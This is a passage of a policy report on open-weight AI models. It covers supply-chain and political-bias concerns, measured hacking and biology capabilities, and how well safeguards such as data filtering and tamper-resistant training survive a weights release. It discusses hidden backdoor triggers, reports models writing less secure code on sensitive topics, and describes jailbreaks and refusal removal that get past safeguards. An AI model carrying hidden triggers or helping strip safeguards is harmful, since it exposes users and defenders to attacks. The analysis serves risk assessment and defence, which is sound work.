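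DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. A carrier also needs spare parts and software updates from the manufacturer, whereas a downloaded model needs nothing from its developer. The comparison works better for products like Composer 2, whose buyers may not know they are using a Chinese model and so cannot plan to replace it.

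A more realistic danger is that Chinese developers stop publishing new models once American companies have come to rely on them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, find that the Chinese government is moving towards a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They attribute Beijing's support for open weights partly to a shortage of computing power, so the policy may change if the shortage eases. American companies would keep the models they have but would need another source for newer ones.

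The chairs found that the United States had no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Amazon released Ergo 11 days later, which narrows that gap without closing it. Their 12 recommendations include:

- a national effort to build American open-weight models;
- a standard for tracing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product;
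- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process;
- systematic testing of Chinese models.

None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment from The Record, a cybersecurity news site (Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026)). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said a year earlier that the company chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025)).

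In July, when reports suggested that the White House might ban Chinese models altogether, nearly 200 American start-ups that used them wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The start-ups argued that a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. A White House official called the reports "baseless speculation". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

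The bans the chairs propose are much narrower than the one the start-ups feared. A start-up with no government contracts and no role in critical infrastructure could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro. An "AI bill of materials" would require some effort from companies, but it would also help those that want to know what they are buying.

### Hidden behaviour and political bias

Running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, and the chairs accept this. A weights file can't send data anywhere on its own, because it only contains the numbers used in a calculation. The risk returns if a company runs the model as an agent with internet access, because the model could then write and run a command that sends data out. The company can prevent this by restricting which addresses the agent's software can contact.

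An open-weight model's answers may reflect its developer's politics. China requires public AI services to follow official values, and Chinese models often give evasive or slanted answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, examines this "information guidance" in Qwen and Kimi K2 and warns that the models spread Chinese information control abroad. This matters more to a school or a newspaper than to a company that uses a model to summarise customer complaints.

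The House chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A programmer is more likely to miss a security flaw than a refusal. This behaviour may be an unintended side effect of training the models to avoid certain subjects, and the finding does not show that anyone planted it.

Publishing the weights makes such problems easier to look for. Testers can run as many prompts as they can afford without the developer noticing, and record the model's internal calculations as it answers. They can also confirm that the file they tested is identical to the one in use, whereas a proprietary developer can change the model behind an API at any time.

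Nobody can search a model's weights for an instruction such as "write worse code if the request mentions Tibet", as a programmer could search code, so testers rely mostly on trying prompts. If a fault appears in a fraction p of ordinary prompts, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects one prompt in 10,000, that chance is 37% after 10,000 tests and 5% after 30,000.

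A deliberate trigger is far harder to find, because whoever plants it can choose a phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token sequences, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Testers can narrow the search by examining the model's internal calculations if they already suspect a topic or a type of behaviour. Even if they find nothing, they can't rule out a hidden trigger, whether the model is French, American or Chinese.

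People who find a bias can try to remove it. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result as R1 1776. This works only for behaviour that someone has already noticed, and it gives no assurance about the rest of the model.

### Whether open weights spread power

Microsoft, Mistral, DoorDash and more than 200 other organisations argued in an open letter in July that open weights stop the gains from AI ending up "in a few hands" (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)). They expect competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers, and say customers can avoid lock-in to one supplier. They acknowledge that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

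A common objection to open-weight models is that only well-funded organisations can run the largest ones. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and holding its weights alone would take 17 workstation graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory each. The compressed version of Sarvam-105B fits on one such card. An individual or a small university can therefore run a useful model on its own hardware, but not the strongest one.

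People can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware to run it, which weakens this objection. Several hosting companies sell access to Kimi K3, and a customer who dislikes one can move to another without changing models. With most proprietary models, every seller needs the developer's permission. Open-weight models lose some of this advantage if licences like Moonshot's require the largest hosts to negotiate with the developer too.

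Open weights let many companies and governments choose how to use a model, but they spread power over training much less. Most users of Large 4 will never have access to the thousands of chips that Mistral needed to train it. The few organisations that can train such models decide which ones to build next and whether to publish them.

Those few can also gain influence by giving models away. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares the Chinese approach to the early strategy of Google and Facebook, which offered free services and made money from users' attention. In July, just after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, China launched an international organisation for AI cooperation in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI rules would gain little support without such popular models.

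## What open weights add to the risk of misuse

When a company publishes a model's weights, attackers, like everyone else, can run the model privately, change it and keep it. How much harm this adds depends on what they could do without the model and on how much the release helps defenders. In late 2026, the evidence of added risk was strongest for cyberattacks and for sexual images of real people. It was much weaker for biological weapons, because most tests in that field measure the knowledge a model contains rather than what someone could do with the model's help.

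### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open-weight models.
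3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study might report that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not whether a reader could find the same information on Wikipedia.

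Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automatic tools for this for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and a proprietary developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security team's. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but once someone fine-tunes an open-weight image model on a particular person and shares it, people with no special skill can use it on a laptop.

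The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. It also dates from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had automated the search for such flaws with an open-weight model. Tests since then give good reason to revise it.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that is much more useful for hacking than a search engine but no better than an open-weight model already on Hugging Face. The release adds a lot of risk compared with the search engine but almost none compared with the existing model, because an attacker could download that one instead.

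The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if every developer compares its model only with the previous release, small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 63%. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning about their own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

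A developer can reply that a rival would soon have published something similar. That may well be true, in which case the release only makes a dangerous ability available some months earlier. But every developer can make the same argument, so it cannot justify the releases taken together. An absolute threshold avoids this problem, though someone has to decide where to set it.

### How well open-weight models can hack

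Governments have tested hacking more thoroughly than any other kind of misuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports how models did on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

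The institute also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. From these results, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

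The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of 100 tasks with Opus 4.5, a criminal who wants to try many targets could buy almost 4,500 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but the institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

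Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2. The institute tested it jointly with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a few days before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best proprietary models completed it in six and seven.

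Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, where a model must build the most powerful attack it can from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it for 20 on average.

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can still be useful to an attacker who can retry without consequences. If each attempt has a 10% chance, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, failed attempts can set off alarms. The Last Ones has no alarms or active defenders, and its designers built in a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it initial access.

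CAISI, the American institute, separately reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, but newer proprietary models scored far higher.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (difficult security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

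A four-month lag could correspond to such a large difference because proprietary models had just improved unusually fast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. In July, the institute warned that it could not predict from its estimate of the lag whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

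By the end of 2026, an open-weight model roughly matched a proprietary model from June at hacking in UK tests. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newest model with Anthropic's on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither completed the most difficult network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so.

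There were too few attempts to tell which of the two models is better, but the results suggest that they are close. Mythos 5 was about five months old when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the lag had stayed roughly the same while the models anyone could download had become much more capable. Each successful attack cost about $42. These networks had no active defenders either, and the institute cautions that the results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

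In October, Barry found a similar lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, where GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model.

### What an attacker can actually use

For the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 comparisons, the testers switched off the filters that American developers place around their models, to measure the models' full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account gets the model with its filters on. For criminals, the gap between the American and open-weight models is therefore smaller than the gap in scores, and for some tasks the open-weight model may be more useful.

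The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. The proprietary model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used a published jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and an attacker usually has no need to state one.

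Anthropic found the next version easy to misuse too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against the protected versions of Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers see Chinese models as dangerous. Still, its finding agrees with the government tests, in which neither Kimi K3 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro refused to attack. All of these results are for models as released, before anyone has used fine-tuning to remove the remaining refusals.

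Some proprietary models resist misuse less well than Claude did. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until the developer fixes such a weakness, an attacker gains little by downloading a less capable model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with proprietary ones. A single answer is unlikely, partly because proprietary models differ widely.

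### Biological risk

In biology, the central question is whether a model would help someone with little training cause harm they otherwise could not. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by acting as the attacker. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology. They assumed an adversary with expertise in machine learning and more than a million dollars for computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

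The altered model scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's best proprietary models, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and one point above it on the remaining test. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. The altered model was good at written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

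Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the work an attacker would have to do, and OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release.

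That conclusion was reasonable for August 2025, but it does not apply to the models of 2026. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its proprietary ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, then by June 2026 an open-weight model had passed the level that worried OpenAI. This is an inference from general scores, and a direct measurement of biological ability could prove it wrong.

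Most of the public evidence from 2026 is about how readily models answer sensitive questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as hacking, and the model refused none of the tasks. SaferAI put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields.

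The models may also no longer differ much in knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on practical biological knowledge. When most leading models score that close to experts on a test, it can't reveal much about the extra risk of the next release.

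High scores may not lead directly to harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They add that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. But the models in those studies were far weaker than today's, and newer ones can help with more than finding facts.

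*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on biology tasks, recommends restricting the most dangerous of the tested abilities in every widely available model. It suggests that developers could offer the other abilities to vetted researchers. A company that publishes its model's weights can't control who uses the model, so it would have to keep any ability it wanted to restrict out of the model.

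### Recorded misuse

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is already beginning to reshape cyber threats. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

An attacker might get this help from a cheap open-weight model or from illicitly resold access to a proprietary one. If resold access is easy to buy, open-weight models add less to the risk, because some attackers would get access to a capable model anyway.

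*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Google's report in May that criminals had been preparing a mass attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to develop the attack. The commentary urges the British government to clarify its investigatory powers "before criminal use becomes routine", which implies that it was not yet routine.

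Some of the most serious reported misuse involves proprietary models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but he wanted safety tests for all powerful models, including closed ones.

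The harm from sexual images was well established before the present generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open-weight image models to create vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent, and cite several incidents with identifiable victims. Even before open-weight image models, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open-weight models made such images easier to produce and let users choose the victim. They also made it possible to generate images of child sexual abuse in numbers that could overwhelm the police.

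This evidence is from early 2024, but the models it describes still work, and no later safeguard can change them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think that trying to stop the spread of general-purpose image models is hopeless. They would rather act against the specialised versions that people share for making such images, and against the distribution of the images themselves.

### Why it is hard to tell which model an attacker used

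An investigator usually sees only a model's output, such as malicious code, a fraudulent email or an image. Text and code rarely show which model produced them, especially after editing. Models trained on one another's answers may also produce similar text, and companies sometimes run a modified model under another name, as OctoAI did with WizardLM 2.

The developer of a proprietary model can match its API records to an attack, and often does so in its published reports. If criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, the police would have to seize those machines to find any records. If criminals rent the model from a hosting company instead, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the model's developer could work with that company to monitor for misuse.

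As a result, published cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves proprietary models. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with proprietary models and 100 with open-weight models on their own computers. If developers detect 30 of the attacks made through their services and the police trace three of the open-weight attacks, proprietary models will account for 91% of the recorded cases but half of the attacks.

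The small number of cases tied to open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare, and no evidence that it is common. The total number of attacks is a better guide, because victims notice an attack whichever model the attacker used. But a rise in that total does not show how much of the increase is due to open weights.

### What defenders gain

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face suffered a breach that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

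Such refusals can happen because someone investigating a break-in has to work with the intruder's code and commands, which a filter can misclassify as an attack. An open-weight model that rarely refuses is useful for this work, but it is dangerous elsewhere for the same reason. It can also run on the victim's own servers, so investigators don't have to send the stolen passwords and customer records in the evidence to another company.

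Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, separately tested GLM-5.2 and found that it investigated security incidents and found flaws about as well as leading American models. It cost about half as much to run. Cisco has released open-weight models designed to find flaws in code. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that an open world needs "an open shield" and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

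Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week.

Delangue and Papadatos disagree mostly because they have different defenders in mind. Delangue's argument fits companies like his own, whose skilled staff can use a new model during an emergency, and software makers that can send one fix to millions of users. Papadatos's argument fits organisations that run old equipment and have few security staff. A release that makes a browser safer can therefore still put a hospital at greater risk. Papadatos probably has the better argument for the most vulnerable organisations, because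 they benefit from a new defensive tool only after someone has turned it into a product they can use.

The Hugging Face case is also limited evidence that investigators need open-weight models. An open-weight model helped when proprietary ones refused, but proprietary developers could reduce that need by giving vetted investigators access with fewer restrictions. Approval takes time, however, and a company in the middle of a breach may not be able to wait. It can immediately use an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

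### The lag as preparation time

Defenders can use the months between the release of a proprietary model and that of its open-weight equivalent to prepare. During that period, the developer can decide who uses the new ability and monitor how they use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through the Project Glasswing programme. Fasano and colleagues write that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had access to models of similar ability.

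Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to look for flaws in its own code. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a dramatic change within a few months, both because the models improved and because Mozilla's engineers learned to use them better. A head start can therefore greatly help a well-staffed software maker.

The lag between proprietary models and equally capable open-weight ones gives developers time to fix flaws, but it protects users less if they install the fixes late. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, because some people are slow to update. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up. A flaw that Mozilla discovers on the day a proprietary model comes out may still be unpatched on some computers when an equally capable model becomes available for download.

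Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

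In this experiment, Mozilla's fix pointed to the flaws, so the attacker did not need a model that could discover new ones. Defenders publish more such hints as they use proprietary models to repair more flaws. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which would also help against attackers who use proprietary models.

Some defenders also get less time to prepare than others. Project Glasswing helped the organisations that Anthropic selected, while everyone else had to wait for those organisations' fixes. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, defenders outside the United States lost time they could have spent using them. A hospital or a small company may not learn what to prepare for until an open-weight model makes the same ability available to attackers.

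The lag shrank from 2025 to 2026, but the American restrictions on rented chips may now lengthen it, so nobody can rely on it staying the same. According to Martin, the NCSC expects that open-weight models will probably have the hacking abilities of today's best proprietary models in 2027. If so, organisations have between a few months and a year to prepare for downloadable models that can break into the simulated network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into.

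## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A safeguard survives a release only if it is part of the weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out any other safeguard. The most durable known safeguard is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. This makes misuse slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It also probably works better for biology than for hacking, though the evidence of added risk is stronger for hacking.

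### Where safeguards sit

| Place | Example | What it does | Comes with the download? | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts on a dangerous subject | Stops the model from learning the subject | Yes | Highest, but fails if the user supplies the missing information |
| Weights | Trained refusals; unlearning, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model | Makes the model decline requests or answer them badly | Yes | Low |
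| Software around the model | Filters on requests and answers | Blocks dangerous text | Only if the developer publishes it | None against a user who leaves it out |
| Service | Identity checks, monitoring, closing accounts | Finds misuse and stops it | No | Lasts while the user depends on the provider |

People can cheaply remove trained refusals from a model they have downloaded. A separate filter can still help a business that wants to protect its chatbot's users. Mistral publishes one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches filters seven times its size, according to The Next Web.

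### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a subject out of a model's training data keeps knowledge of it out of the model. They chose biology that could be used in weapons, and measured the model's knowledge with questions related to that danger but harmless in themselves.

The software first searched every training document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it judged harmless, which cut the removals there to 4.96%. Filtering took less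 than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, using some of the remaining documents twice so that all the models trained on the same amount.

Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing among four answers scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, all these models were weaker than commercial models of the same size,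 and the filter removed so much harmless text that it may have caused damage standard tests miss.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. The best defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much.

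Filtering also held up better when nobody was attacking it. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

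Running 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap and expect the obstacle to be the data. The harmless set of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one might need rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and an attacker might manage with a much cheaper set.

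### When the user supplies the information

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model still learns from the remaining data how to read and apply a text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

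This is a serious weakness if a model can search the web, as most agents now can. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search could find the same text without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may also need help understanding the text. Casper and colleagues note in favour of filtering that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching it. They knew of no test of this on large models.

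A more capable model might also infer some of the facts that filtering removed. Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, gives this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* as one reason it treats filtering as an open research question.

### Which subjects a developer can filter out

Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of specialised knowledge, where the facts come from a fairly small set of documents. Casper and colleagues report that it works poorly on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Its effectiveness also depends on how the developer filters. OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss.

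Removing dangerous material is least promising as a safeguard against cyberattacks. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can already do much of what an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security as an unsolved problem. A developer that wants to sell a strong coding model also has little reason to remove the material that makes it strong.

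### Filtering in larger models

Studies from 2026 suggest that filtering a subject out of training data prevents more learning of it as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical words and phrases, which spared more of the harmless text than removing whole documents. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th.

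Rathi and Radford found that a model that had never seen medical terms could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. This partly answers the worry that a model must understand a danger to avoid it. They think the model simply learns to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

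It is less clear that filtering becomes harder to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models, which developers usually release as open weights. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Further training restored the lost ability for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, which removes the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

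The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, so any forecast for models of that size is a long extrapolation.

### Training weights to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive further training meant to remove them. Some methods simulate an attack during training and reward the model for withstanding it. Others disrupt the internal patterns that harmful answers depend on.

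So far these methods have disappointed. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues find that even the best hold for only several hundred in tests by other researchers. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and found that every model's refusals failed under at least one kind of modification. The likely reason is that later-stage training suppresses what a model knows without erasing it.

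Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might work better during the main stage of training, before the knowledge forms. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but kept some of them to train against. After every 50 ordinary steps, their software took one step designed to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, that step changes the weights w as follows:

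w ← w + c × η × ∇L

L is the model's prediction error on the medical text, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, η is the size of an ordinary step and c is a multiplier. Ordinary training uses a minus sign because it reduces the error.

Glarou and Jaggi had to train their largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, on 2.09 million tokens before it matched an unfiltered model on medical papers. After filtering alone, it needed only 0.10 million tokens, and after filtering followed by unlearning, it needed 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times as many tokens for the smallest model to twenty times as many for the largest.

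That is a large relative gain from a simple change, with limited damage to other subjects. The absolute figure is still tiny, at 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. It is not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used different models, a different subject and a different test of recovery.

### Modules withheld at release

A developer may want to sell a full model to vetted customers and publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. With filtering, it would have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run.

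One method adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the modules that are switched on, and the main module is always on. In a test with real data, training on virology text always adjusted the virology module, but adjusted the shared part of the network only about half the time. Much of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in that module, which the developer can delete before release. Four such modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, allow 16 versions of the model.

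In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. Deletion worked better than filtering when half the training documents had no subject label. In that case, the modular model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as one that had completed 85%. A model that has completed 60% of its training still knows a good deal, so poor labelling weakens both methods.

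Someone who downloads the reduced version can't switch the missing module back on, but can try to teach the model the subject again. Roland and colleagues tested this with only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

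Watermarks are meant to help an investigator find out which model produced a text or image, or which original a modified model came from, but they don't stop misuse.

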